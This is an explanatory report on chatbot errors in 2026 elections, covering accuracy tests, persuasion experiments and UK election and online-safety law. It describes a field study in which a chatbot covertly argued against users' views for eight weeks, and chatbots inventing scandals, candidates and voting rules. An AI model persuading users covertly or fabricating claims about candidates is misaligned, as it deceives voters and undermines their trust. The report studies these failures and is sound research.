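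The models were also older than those Demos tested and mostly worked without web search. Newer models should do better on recent events. But many people who search Google with a question now get an AI Overview, so the comparison between AI and ordinary search is less clear than it was.

### Whether chatbots change political opinions

Invented scandals and misreported policies could also affect an election by changing what voters think of a candidate. Most research on this has tested chatbots told to persuade. As far as anyone knows, none of the services in the Demos test had been told to do so, so this research is a better guide to what conversation with a chatbot can do than to what happened in Scotland.

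The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. In an average version of the experiment, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side compared with people who had no such conversation. In one part of the study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

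Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Of 466,769 claims that the researchers checked, 19% were mostly inaccurate, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce the least accurate claims. The false claims do not seem to be what made the chatbots persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims, though voters can still end up believing them.

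Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025. Donald Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

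People in these experiments talk about politics because researchers pay them to. A field experiment from November 2026 shows how much that matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the people with an ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

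The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a ballot on the policy, the quiet persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. Four in ten people in the quiet persuasion group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. The estimated effect on those who did encounter it was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. A passing mention may also be much weaker than a long argument.

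A false answer about a Scottish candidate partly resembles each case. As in the open conversation, the voter has raised the subject and is presumably interested in the reply. But the false statement may be one sentence in a long answer, which is closer to a passing mention. The research on persuasion doesn't apply to practical errors, such as telling voters they need photo ID, because voters with no reason to doubt the claim can believe it after reading it once, without any argument.

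Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. This figure isn't directly comparable with Opinium's 20% of adults, because it is a share of conversations rather than of people. Someone who has 200 conversations with a chatbot during a campaign and asks about the election in one of them would be among the 20%, even though only 0.5% of their conversations were about the election.

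### Why the two percentages cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the 20% of adults who used AI for election information by the 34.1% of responses that contained errors across all five services does not show how many people chatbots misled. The result would be 6.8% of adults, or about 295,000 people if Scotland had about 4.3 million registered voters, as the turnout suggests.

The result is not even a rough estimate, because the 34.1% reflects the questions and services that Demos chose, and voters used a different mix of services. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 75.9% used ChatGPT, which had a higher error rate than the combined rate for the five services, and 27.2% used Microsoft's Copilot, which Demos did not test. Voters may also have asked easier questions, or asked several and so been more likely to get an error. Some who got a wrong answer will have noticed the mistake or read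 the right answer elsewhere.

A better calculation would need at least these terms:

People misled = *N* × *u* × (1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ) × *b*

Here *N* is the number of registered voters, *u* the share who used AI for election information, *e* the error rate for the questions they asked, *k* the number of questions each of them asked, and *b* the share of people given a false answer who believed it. The table keeps *u* at 20% and varies the rest. The values in the last two columns are invented, and the formula assumes that errors are independent.

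| | Simple multiplication | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 34.1% | 5% | 34.1% |
| Questions per person (*k*) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Share who believed the error (*b*) | 100% | 30% | 80% |
| People misled | 295,000 | 13,000 | 494,000 |

The high case is 38 times the low one, and neither is absurd. The surveys and the Demos test provide no value for *k* or *b*, and *e* is known only for the questions in the test. The value for *u* is a UK figure applied to Scotland.

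Even voters who were misled may not have lost or changed their vote. A person wrongly told to bring ID loses their vote only if they have no ID and stay at home for that reason. A false scandal changes a vote only if the voter was willing to consider that candidate. Effects on different voters can also cancel out. Among people who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% told Yousefi and colleagues that the answer made them view the politician less favourably and 9.6% said more favourably, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

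No known study measures how many votes chatbot errors prevented or changed in Scotland. The closest evidence is the Strathclyde survey, which found that 7% used a chatbot to help them decide. If the same share of people who voted used one this way, that would be about 160,000 voters, or some 2,200 in an average constituency. The SNP won Banffshire and Buchan Coast by 364 votes, so chatbots could in principle have affected the result in a seat like that. But the survey did not establish whether the answers were wrong, or whether anyone voted differently because of them.

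In February, three months before the vote, the Scottish Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked how much AI-generated fake news would influence the result. Carman (2026) reports in *Fake News, Real Concern* that most of the roughly 735 people asked expected at least a fair amount of influence. These were predictions, and they concerned fake news in general rather than chatbots' answers. To measure the actual effect of the chatbots' errors, researchers would have to ask non-voters soon after polling day what they had believed about ID and deadlines and where they had learned it, then compare their accounts with chat histories that volunteers agreed to share.

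## What other tests found in 2026

Between January 2026 and the US midterm elections of 3 November, at least seven other organisations tested chatbots on elections or current affairs. They found overall error rates from 0% to about 36%, though some headlines gave figures of nearly half, or even 90%. Demos found errors in 34.1% of all responses from its five services combined, which is near the top of that range. But the testers asked very different questions and counted different things as errors.

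### The Senedd election in May

Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, on the same day that Scotland voted, so a test by BBC Wales is the closest comparison with the Demos test. Reporters posed as three fictional voters that the National Centre for Social Research had helped design. As Summer describes in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok a few details about each voter and asked whom to vote for, who was standing locally and how the voting system worked.

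All six chatbots explained the voting system correctly, although Wales was using it for the first time. The Senedd had passed the law introducing it in 2024, so explanations had plenty of time to appear on the web and in the models' training text.

The chatbots did worse on candidates. Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency, and ChatGPT and Meta AI named people who were not on the official lists. Gemini offered names that might "usually" appear in Blaenau Gwent Caerffili Rhymni. They included Hefin David, a former Senedd member who died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was standing elsewhere. Many of the other lists were accurate but incomplete. Claude said Rhun ap Iorwerth had led Plaid Cymru "until recently", although he was still its leader.

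Demos asked about candidates before nominations closed, when the chatbots had no official lists to draw on. BBC Wales still found wrong names in results it published in election week, some time after the official lists came out. The BBC Wales test was small, with 54 combinations of three voters, three questions and six chatbots, and Summer gives no error rate.

Some chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for, but with more prompting each recommended one or two parties to at least one voter. For "Lauren", a lorry driver worried about the cost of living and the NHS, ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru and Grok suggested Reform UK. An error rate doesn't measure such differences, because neither answer is a factual mistake.

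Google replied that Gemini prompts users to double-check its answers, and Microsoft said Copilot encourages them to verify details. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could make mistakes and said it was working on accuracy.

### Forum AI's 36% and 90%

Later in May the start-up Forum AI published a much larger test using American news questions. It put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, had at least one factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

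The questions were quite different from those in the Demos test, though the figure looks very close. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* includes Iran, the economy and AI among its "voting-relevant" topics, as well as election procedures. The test counts a wrong figure for health insurance premiums in Arkansas as an error, though it would not stop anybody from voting.

The marking is another reason for caution. Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time. ChatGPT had errors in about 9% of its responses across all topics, and a modest number of wrong verdicts could halve or double that rate. They would have less effect on the wide gap between ChatGPT and Claude (41%) or Grok (43%). Gemini's rate was 25%.

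Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Anchor Change's newsletter article *Voters are using AI to fact-check* described the tools in its subtitle as "wrong 90% of the time". That is a misreading, because an accurate answer could also fail for citing a state-owned news site. The article's author discloses being one of Forum AI's experts.

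Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

### Voting rules in American states

States United, an American non-profit, asked some of the simplest questions, about how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were. In September and October 2025 it collected 497 responses and found factual errors in 6.9% of those from Google's AI summaries and 8.2% of those from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026 it collected another 402 responses and found no errors.

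The second round covered three states, compared with six in the first, and added questions on postal voting, polling places and candidates. Around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries on election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were nine-word lists of this kind, which left almost no room for a false statement.

ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The researchers recorded these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

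A result of zero leaves some uncertainty too. If a test finds no errors in *n* independent responses, a common rule of thumb gives the highest true rate that would still be reasonably likely:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Excluding the 79 lists of links leaves 323 responses, so the limit is just under 1%. Excluding the other lists that Google returned would make it somewhat higher. Either way, errors on these basic questions had become rare.

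The change at Google may help explain why AI Overviews answered only 11% of Demos's prompts. States United found in spot checks that Google still wrote summaries on other subjects on days when election queries got only links. That makes it more likely that Google deliberately limited election summaries in Scotland, although the evidence comes from another country and the month before.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, asked much harder questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 20 prompts for each of ten states to six models in June 2026, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen of each state's prompts were ordinary voters' questions, prepared with advice from current and former election officials. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading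 claims.

The main result comes from the 900 English responses to the ordinary questions. Analysts judged 71% accurate and complete, 16% incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. ISD combined the last two groups and concluded that 12% of responses could mislead voters in ways that affected their ability to vote.

This figure may be too low. ISD's marking rules defined an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. If the analysts applied that rule strictly, up to 29% of the responses could have caused voters problems.

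OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its English responses accurate and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3 (66%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (63%) and Meta's Muse Spark (61%) were far behind. Across all six models, 71% of responses were accurate and complete in English but only 55% in Spanish, mostly because more of the Spanish answers left out something important.

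Many of the mistakes involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona voters whose signatures officials could not match had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, which would have been two days later. This error seems to have the same cause as a chatbot giving Scottish voters the UK ID rule, since in both cases most of the available text describes a different rule.

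The models also did better when asked about a rule directly. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can use the voter's signature if the number is missing. When ISD asked about the number, 10 of 12 responses included this exception. Of the nine responses that mentioned the number in answer to a broader question, only four did. A Scottish voter who asked "Do I need photo ID?" may therefore have had a better chance of a correct answer than one who asked what they needed to vote. The second question is closer to Robinson's paraphrase of the Demos question.

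ISD's leading questions gave more encouraging results. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and endorsed it in 1%. However, most of the claims were well known, and fact-checkers had already covered them. Five of the six models failed to refute a vaguer claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the good results may not extend to very local claims, which would include rumours about constituency candidates.

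### The IFPG study and its link to the Demos coverage

By October, Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American non-profit, had paid for the largest collection of answers so far. Its contractor was Dewey Digital, the digital arm of the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports 151,872 answers from seven services about 63 close races.

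The researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This partly addresses a weakness in the Demos test, whose questions came from researchers. However, people may not ask a chatbot the same things they type into Google.

In a sample of answers from October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner does not give the size of the sample, so the figure of 150,000 answers can't be used to judge how precise these percentages are.

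About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven services contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%, and leaving out Claude and Copilot would cut the combined rate from 13.9% to about 8%. The choice of services can greatly change a combined rate, as including Replika did in the Demos test.

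OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's (2026) report for the American broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were all later than the true ones. In a separate test by NPR, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed.

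Tim Chambers, who wrote *A Scottish Post* about the Demos test, co-founded and heads Dewey Digital. NPR first reported that Chambers worked for IFPG, then corrected this to Dewey Square Group. The firm studies how AI services describe candidates, so it has a professional interest in people taking the subject seriously.

The warnings in Chambers's article and the IFPG study are connected, but that is no reason to reject the Demos figures Chambers reported.

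### Voter guides for every American county

The Washington Post set a task closer to the Scottish questions about local candidates. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every county in the United States, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. A chatbot had to identify the right congressional district before it could list the right candidates for the House of Representatives.

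In 48% of cases the chatbot named no district. Of the guides that did name one, 22% had the wrong one. As shares of all the guides, that gives:

Wrong district: 52% × 22% ≈ 11%

Right district: 52% × 78% ≈ 41%

Wilkins (2026) described this as "a nearly 48-percent error rate" in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. That figure is the share of guides that gave no district, which is unhelpful but not false. The 44.4% figure for the Demos test is based on a similar mistake, since it also counts missing answers as errors.

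Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than a fifth of addresses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode were wrong least often, but mainly because they usually didn't name a district. Some guides also got the races wrong. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and AI Mode said Steny Hoyer, a retiring congressman, was defending his seat.

Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides. (Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, which also has partnerships with OpenAI and Perplexity.) Microsoft said it was looking into the results, and Google said its systems check AI Mode's claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned their partnerships with Democracy Works, whose data cover voting procedures much better than candidates.

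Most chatbots warned users that the guide could be wrong or sent them to an official tool, but the warning often came at the end, after hundreds of words of confident and partly incorrect detail.

### The same question on different days

Demos collected all its answers on one day, whereas the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks for its benchmark. Its staff then marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and asylum support.

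Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But models repeatedly gave outdated facts, and they presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The false claim about ID in the Demos test is an error of the second kind. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

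Averaging over hundreds of responses removes most random day-to-day variation, but not changes that affect many answers together. Google's move to lists of links affected many election queries at once, and States United saw written summaries return from 10 to 12 February and again on 19 February before disappearing. A one-day test of Google could have found summaries or almost none, depending on the date, however many questions it asked. The 11% that Demos recorded for AI Overviews is therefore its least dependable figure for the campaign as a whole.

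Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous checks to benefit policymakers and the public. Even three test days per election would help: one before nominations close, one after the lists appear and one in the final week.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked models about claims it was checking and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It does not say how many answers it examined, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

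### Why the rates run from 0% to nearly half

The table compares the tests that asked about elections and published enough detail. It leaves out Full Fact, whose benchmark covered wider subjects.

| Test and date of answers | Main questions | Version and web search | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January and February | Voting procedure, candidates for state office | Free ChatGPT; Google summaries and links | Any false claim, but not missing names | 0% |
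| Demos, 27 March | Voting rules, local candidates, scandals | Free versions; use of search unclear | Responses with factual errors | 34.1% of all responses from five services combined |
| BBC Wales, about early May | Party choice, local candidates, voting system | Not stated | Examples only | No rate |
| Forum AI, published in May | News, including election topics | Not stated | Any factual error, marked by AI judges | Nearly 36% of election answers |
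| ISD, June | Voting procedure in ten states | Free default models, five of six through APIs; search on | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% in English |
| The same ISD responses | The same | The same | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% in English |
| IFPG, October | Voting logistics | Not stated | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| The same IFPG sample | The same | The same | Able to mislead a voter | 5.9% |
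| Washington Post, published in October | Ballot for a given address | Not stated | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named one, 11% of all guides |

Changing what counts as an error can change the error rate several-fold. ISD's English responses have an error rate of 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether outdated and incomplete answers count. IFPG's figure falls by more than half if only potentially harmful errors count. The published accounts of the Demos test give no such breakdown, so nobody can tell what share of the errors behind its 34.1% figure could have caused someone to lose their vote.

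The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. States United asked basic questions about voting in Pennsylvania and found no errors. A few months later, ISD asked about exceptions, recent court rulings and what happens after a mistake on a postal ballot in the same state, and found outdated or inaccurate information in 16% of responses. Most voters probably have the simpler questions, but those in unusual situations have a greater need for reliable answers.

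The accuracy of a chatbot's answers probably depends more on how much good, current text exists about a subject than on whether the subject is a rule or a person. The Welsh results and States United's incomplete lists fit a pattern of chatbots being good at procedure and bad at candidates, but IFPG's results don't. Only 5.1% of answers to all its questions, including those on candidates, had a clear factual error, compared with 13.9% for voting logistics. The two figures use slightly different definitions, and IFPG chose some of the most closely watched races in the country, where a search finds plenty of material. A Scottish constituency gets a small fraction of that coverage.

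Web search also makes a difference within a single test. ISD switched search on for its models, but some answers had no citations, probably because the model had not searched. Only about a third of those answers were complete. However, models that cited more sources were not consistently more accurate. The two most accurate of the six models were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini, which cited the most.

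The effect of paying for a chatbot is unknown. The tests that specify a version used free or default ones, and none compared these with a paid service. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that tests through an API may also miss election safeguards in the companies' own apps.

### Newer models and the Scottish questions

OpenAI complained that Demos had tested an outdated version of ChatGPT, and later results give this some support. ChatGPT had errors in 46.2% of its responses in March, but three later tests, with different questions and different markers, each gave a figure of around 10%. Forum AI found errors in about 9% of responses in May, 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers fell short of ISD's standard in June, and IFPG's figure for October was one in ten.

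The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because States United found no errors in free ChatGPT's answers to easy questions about American elections a month or two before the Demos test. In May, ChatGPT was still giving BBC Wales the wrong names for Welsh candidates. The model probably both improved during the year and handled American elections better than Scottish or Welsh ones.

The Anchor Change article suggests that Scotland was probably not a high enough priority for the companies. This is a guess, but it fits the dates and coverage of their election partnerships, which served American voters.

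Grok, by contrast, had the lowest error rate of the four chatbots in the Demos test, at 8.97%, but the highest in Forum AI's. In ISD's test, 34% of Grok's English answers were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Full Fact's trial lists 33 errors that models made before Full Fact published its fact-checks. Grok appears in 23 of them and ChatGPT in nine. Many of those errors concerned pictures and videos, which Demos did not test. Even so, the Demos ranking is a poor basis for choosing Grok over ChatGPT in another election.

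There is little evidence on the newest models. Gardner names the services in the October study but not the models they used, so the study's results can't show whether a particular release made a difference. ISD's results for individual models date from June, before OpenAI's GPT-6 series.

Nobody is known to have asked the services Demos's Scottish questions again. Repeating the test now would show whether they give the right rule on voter ID, but the questions about candidates would be much easier because the official lists and the results are online. A fairer test would have to take place during another campaign. Scotland's next council elections are due in May 2027. Council candidates get even less coverage than those for the Parliament, and voters again won't need photo ID.

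## The Electoral Commission's warning and what UK law covers

In April, the Electoral Commission launched a pilot to detect political deepfakes, which are AI-made audio or video clips of real people saying or doing things they never did. Demos had run its chatbot test in March and would publish the results in May.

The Electoral Commission and a Home Office innovation unit ran the pilot in England, Scotland and Wales from April to June. Software scanned online content for clips that misled voters about the election process or misrepresented a candidate. A human analyst reviewed each suspected deepfake before the Commission acted. The Commission could then refer the clip to the police or ask a platform to remove it, but it could not take anything down itself.

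### What the pilot found

Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told MPs on 19 May that early results showed ten concerning posts among the 900,000 the Commission had analysed (Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee, *Modernising Elections*, 2026). By October, the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, was giving a total of about three million posts, of which the software flagged 147 and staff judged ten to be seriously misleading (Ball, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, 2026).

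The pilot was still running when Stockwell spoke, which probably explains why the totals differ, though it would mean that another two million posts produced no new cases. About one post in 90,000 was a problem based on the lower total, and about one in 300,000 based on the higher one. Staff dismissed 137 of the 147 flagged posts, so the software needed human review. Neither account includes the number of deepfakes the software missed, which staff could not have learned by checking only the posts it flagged.

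On polling day Rangarajan said that the Electoral Commission had worked with partners to remove false information and had seen no significant deepfakes. The Commission's *Post count statement* (2026) also reported no significant deepfakes in the Scottish Parliament election specifically.

None of this conflicts with the Demos results, because the pilot looked for fake audio and video in posts, while Demos found errors in written replies that only the user sees. A chatbot could have given thousands of Scots the wrong polling date, and the Commission's software would have had no post to flag.

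The Commission could not always get posts removed either. Azzurra Moores, who leads Demos's work on information ecosystems, told the same committee that the Commission had asked X to remove an account that was spreading a lot of election misinformation. X refused because the account did not break its rules, and Moores accepted that X was within its rights.

In October Rangarajan described the next version of the system, which would warn candidates and parties about a serious deepfake within three hours of it appearing. He called the approach "perpetrator neutral", because finding whoever made a clip can take weeks or months, by which time the election is usually over. A three-hour warning suits a video that spreads from one account to many, but it would do little about an accusation of nepotism that Replika generated against a candidate, since there is no post to trace.

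Rangarajan also doubted whether the Commission was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and thought others could do it better. Monitoring chatbots would need different methods, with staff questioning the services repeatedly, as Full Fact did for its benchmark.

### Rangarajan's reply to Demos

Rangarajan responded to the Demos findings on 20 May by saying that the law "should go further" and calling for clearer duties on AI platforms, with Ofcom to enforce them. His position on chatbots was stronger than anything in the Commission's statements about the pilot.

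Rangarajan also said that half of voters had seen misleading information in 2024. This figure comes from a Commission survey about that year's general election, in which over half of voters said they had seen misleading information about parties or candidates and around a quarter said they had seen or heard a deepfake. The figure covers misleading information from every source, so it doesn't measure the effect of chatbots. At most 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the weeks around the election, so chatbots could have misled only a minority of the voters who reported seeing misleading information.

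People's reports of what they have seen also depend heavily on what they are asked. Stockwell cited a poll in which about 6% of UK voters could recall a specific political deepfake from the same campaign, compared with the Commission's figure of a quarter. Florence Eshalomi, who chairs the committee, told him that her staff had recently had to tell her a post was fake. Some people will have seen a deepfake without realising it, and others will have wrongly suspected a genuine clip.

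The Commission promised a statutory report on the Scottish election for the autumn, drawing on evidence from voters, candidates, campaigners and election staff, but does not appear to have published it by early December. It published its report on the Senedd election in September. *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026) gives that report's main findings, including that more than half of people in Wales saw misinformation before the election and 12% saw deepfake material, while 86% of voters were confident that the election was well run.

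Betteley's account does not mention chatbots. Asking similar questions in Scotland would produce another figure for misinformation from all sources, but would not show whether anyone had got a wrong date or a false ID rule from an AI service.

### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act places duties mainly on search engines and on services where users share content with each other. Most chatbots did not exist when the government designed the Act. According to *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Act covers chatbots that people use as search engines, that produce pornography or that operate within social media. It generally does not cover images and videos that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic.

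Of the five services in the Demos test, AI Overviews seem the most clearly covered, since they are part of Google Search. ChatGPT and Gemini probably count as search services, at least in part, because they can search the web. Grok may be covered as part of a social network, because it is built into X, where users can share its answers. Replika is the hardest to classify, because its conversations are mostly private.

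Officials have differed on how large the gap is. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), Ofcom told companies that the Act was highly likely to cover AI-generated content. But early in 2026, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology was concerned that the law might need to change to bring chatbots under proper oversight. Ofcom had acknowledged that it lacked the powers to act against a Grok tool that made fake nude images.

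Most of the errors Demos found would not breach the Act even if it covered the chatbot. The Act's duties to adults concern illegal content, and giving the wrong election date is not illegal. Even if ChatGPT is a search service under the Act, Ofcom could not penalise OpenAI for giving a voter a polling date that was wrong by more than two months.

An earlier version of the legislation might have given Ofcom more power to act. The draft Online Safety Bill of 2021 would have let it regulate some legal content that could seriously harm an adult physically or psychologically, and people expected this to include various kinds of misinformation. Those powers were dropped from the bill in late 2022, as the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises Ofcom on misinformation, recounts in its first report. The final Act still provided for the committee but left out most of the powers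 it was meant to advise on.

The dropped powers would not clearly have covered a wrong election date either, because missing the chance to vote is neither a physical nor a psychological injury. Scottish voters aged 16 and 17 count as children under the Act, but its separate protections for children don't help because they also concern physical and psychological harm.

### False statements about a candidate

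Under section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is an offence, before or during an election, to try to affect a candidate's chances by making or publishing a false statement of fact about their personal character or conduct. Someone who believed the statement on reasonable grounds has a defence. A separate order governs Scottish Parliament elections and contains an equivalent offence.

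In 2010 an election court overturned the victory of Phil Woolas, a Labour MP, under section 106 because his campaign material contained false claims about an opponent. The offence was written for cases like his, in which a candidate has an obvious motive.

Replika's invented accusation of nepotism meets one part of the offence because it is a false statement of fact about a candidate's conduct. But the statement must also be made for the purpose of affecting the election, and nothing in the Demos results suggests that Replika's maker had that purpose. Prosecutors would have to show that a person or company did, which they could do if someone had set up a chatbot to smear a candidate but not for an ordinary hallucination.

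The law is a greater risk to a user who repeats the accusation. An activist who copies it into a Facebook post to damage the candidate has published a false statement for the purpose the law forbids. The activist could claim to have believed the chatbot, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was a reasonable ground for that belief. Its decision may well depend on whether the chatbot gave a source and whether the activist opened it.

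The offence does not cover most false statements about policy. Gemini's mistake about a candidate's position on assisted dying concerned a political view, so it would probably fall outside section 106 even if someone had published it deliberately.

In a February briefing, Full Fact (2026) said it was unclear whether the offence covers fabricated audio and video, such as deepfakes, and asked the government to publish guidance or amend the law. In April 2025, the Electoral Commission had asked for the law to mention digitally manipulated statements explicitly. A month later, the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined threats to candidates, recommended making the offence easier to enforce and considering whether it should go beyond personal character. These changes would help against people who use AI to lie, but prosecutors would still have to prove a purpose, so chatbot errors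 would remain outside the offence.

Undue influence, another election offence, comes closer to covering the wrong date ChatGPT gave. In the version that applies to UK general elections, it includes acts designed to deceive people about how an election is run, which could include sending voters a false polling date to keep them at home. ChatGPT's date was not designed to deceive, so it falls outside this offence for the same reason it falls outside section 106.

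### Defamation and the limits of a private lawsuit

Defamation is a civil claim, so the injured person has to bring it. Under the Defamation and Malicious Publication (Scotland) Act 2021, people can sue over a false statement made to someone else if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them, so defamation suits chatbot errors better than section 106 does.

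A candidate whom a chatbot has falsely accused would face several difficulties in using defamation law. The candidate may never learn of the accusation, and one reply to one voter will rarely cause serious harm. If a chatbot gave 500 voters the same story, the harm could be serious, but the evidence would be in the company's records. The company could also point to its standard warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and argue that readers would not take the answer as established fact.

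It is also uncertain whom the candidate could sue. The 2021 Act generally limits claims to the author, editor or publisher of a statement, and those terms do not clearly describe a company whose software composes a new reply for each user. Demos wants the law to make AI companies liable for what their chatbots produce.

Timing is also a problem. A candidate normally has a year to bring a claim, but an election campaign lasts a few weeks. Damages awarded after the May election cannot restore lost votes, although the prospect of paying them might make a company more careful.

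| Error in the Demos test | Illegal content under the Online Safety Act | Offence of false statements about a candidate | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented nepotism by a candidate | Only if it amounts to an offence | Right subject, but no purpose of affecting the result | Possible, if the harm is serious |
| Cleared people linked to a live fraud investigation | Only if it amounts to an offence | Only if they were candidates, and again no purpose | Possible, if it named them and the harm is serious |
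| Wrong position on assisted dying | Very unlikely | Probably political, not personal | Unlikely |
| Invented candidate | No | No real candidate | Nobody to bring a claim |
| Wrong election date or false ID rule | No | Not about a candidate | Nobody's reputation at stake |

The table applies the general rules to the errors, and a court could view a particular case differently. The last row is the most important for voters and lists the errors that current law does least to address.

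The Electoral Commission cannot fill this gap. It regulates political money and oversees how elections run, but has no general power over what campaigners say, let alone what a chatbot tells voters. Rangarajan said in October that the Commission's job was not to judge candidates' rival claims, and that it concentrated on falsehoods that could undermine the running of the election. A wrong polling date is clearly one of these. The Commission could publish a correction or ask OpenAI to fix the answer, as AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft to do in 2023, but it could not order OpenAI to fix it.

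Responsibility is also divided between parliaments. The Commission reports to the Scottish, UK and Welsh Parliaments, and *The Electoral Commission and the Scottish Parliament* (Bosse, 2026) describes how Holyrood funds and oversees it. MSPs can change defamation law in Scotland and most of the rules for their own elections, but the regulation of internet services is reserved to Westminster. If a UK bill amended section 106, the Scottish rules might therefore need a matching change, while only Westminster could give Ofcom new duties.

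### The new power over AI services

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, a month after the Demos test, and contains the UK's main new power over chatbots. Section 248 adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, letting the Secretary of State extend that Act to AI services through regulations, without a new bill.

The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of the service, so all five services in the Demos test would qualify. Regulations made under it can give AI companies the same duties as social media and search companies, let Ofcom demand information and impose fines, and apply to providers outside the UK. Stephenson Harwood puts the maximum penalty for breaching the Online Safety Act at 10% of global revenue.

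But ministers can use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", the crimes the Online Safety Act treats as most serious. Full Fact wants Parliament to add undue influence and false statements about candidates to these offences. Regulations also cannot change the Act's definition of harm as physical or psychological. They therefore cannot cover a wrong election date, which is neither illegal nor harmful under that definition. Ministers would need new primary legislation to cover it.

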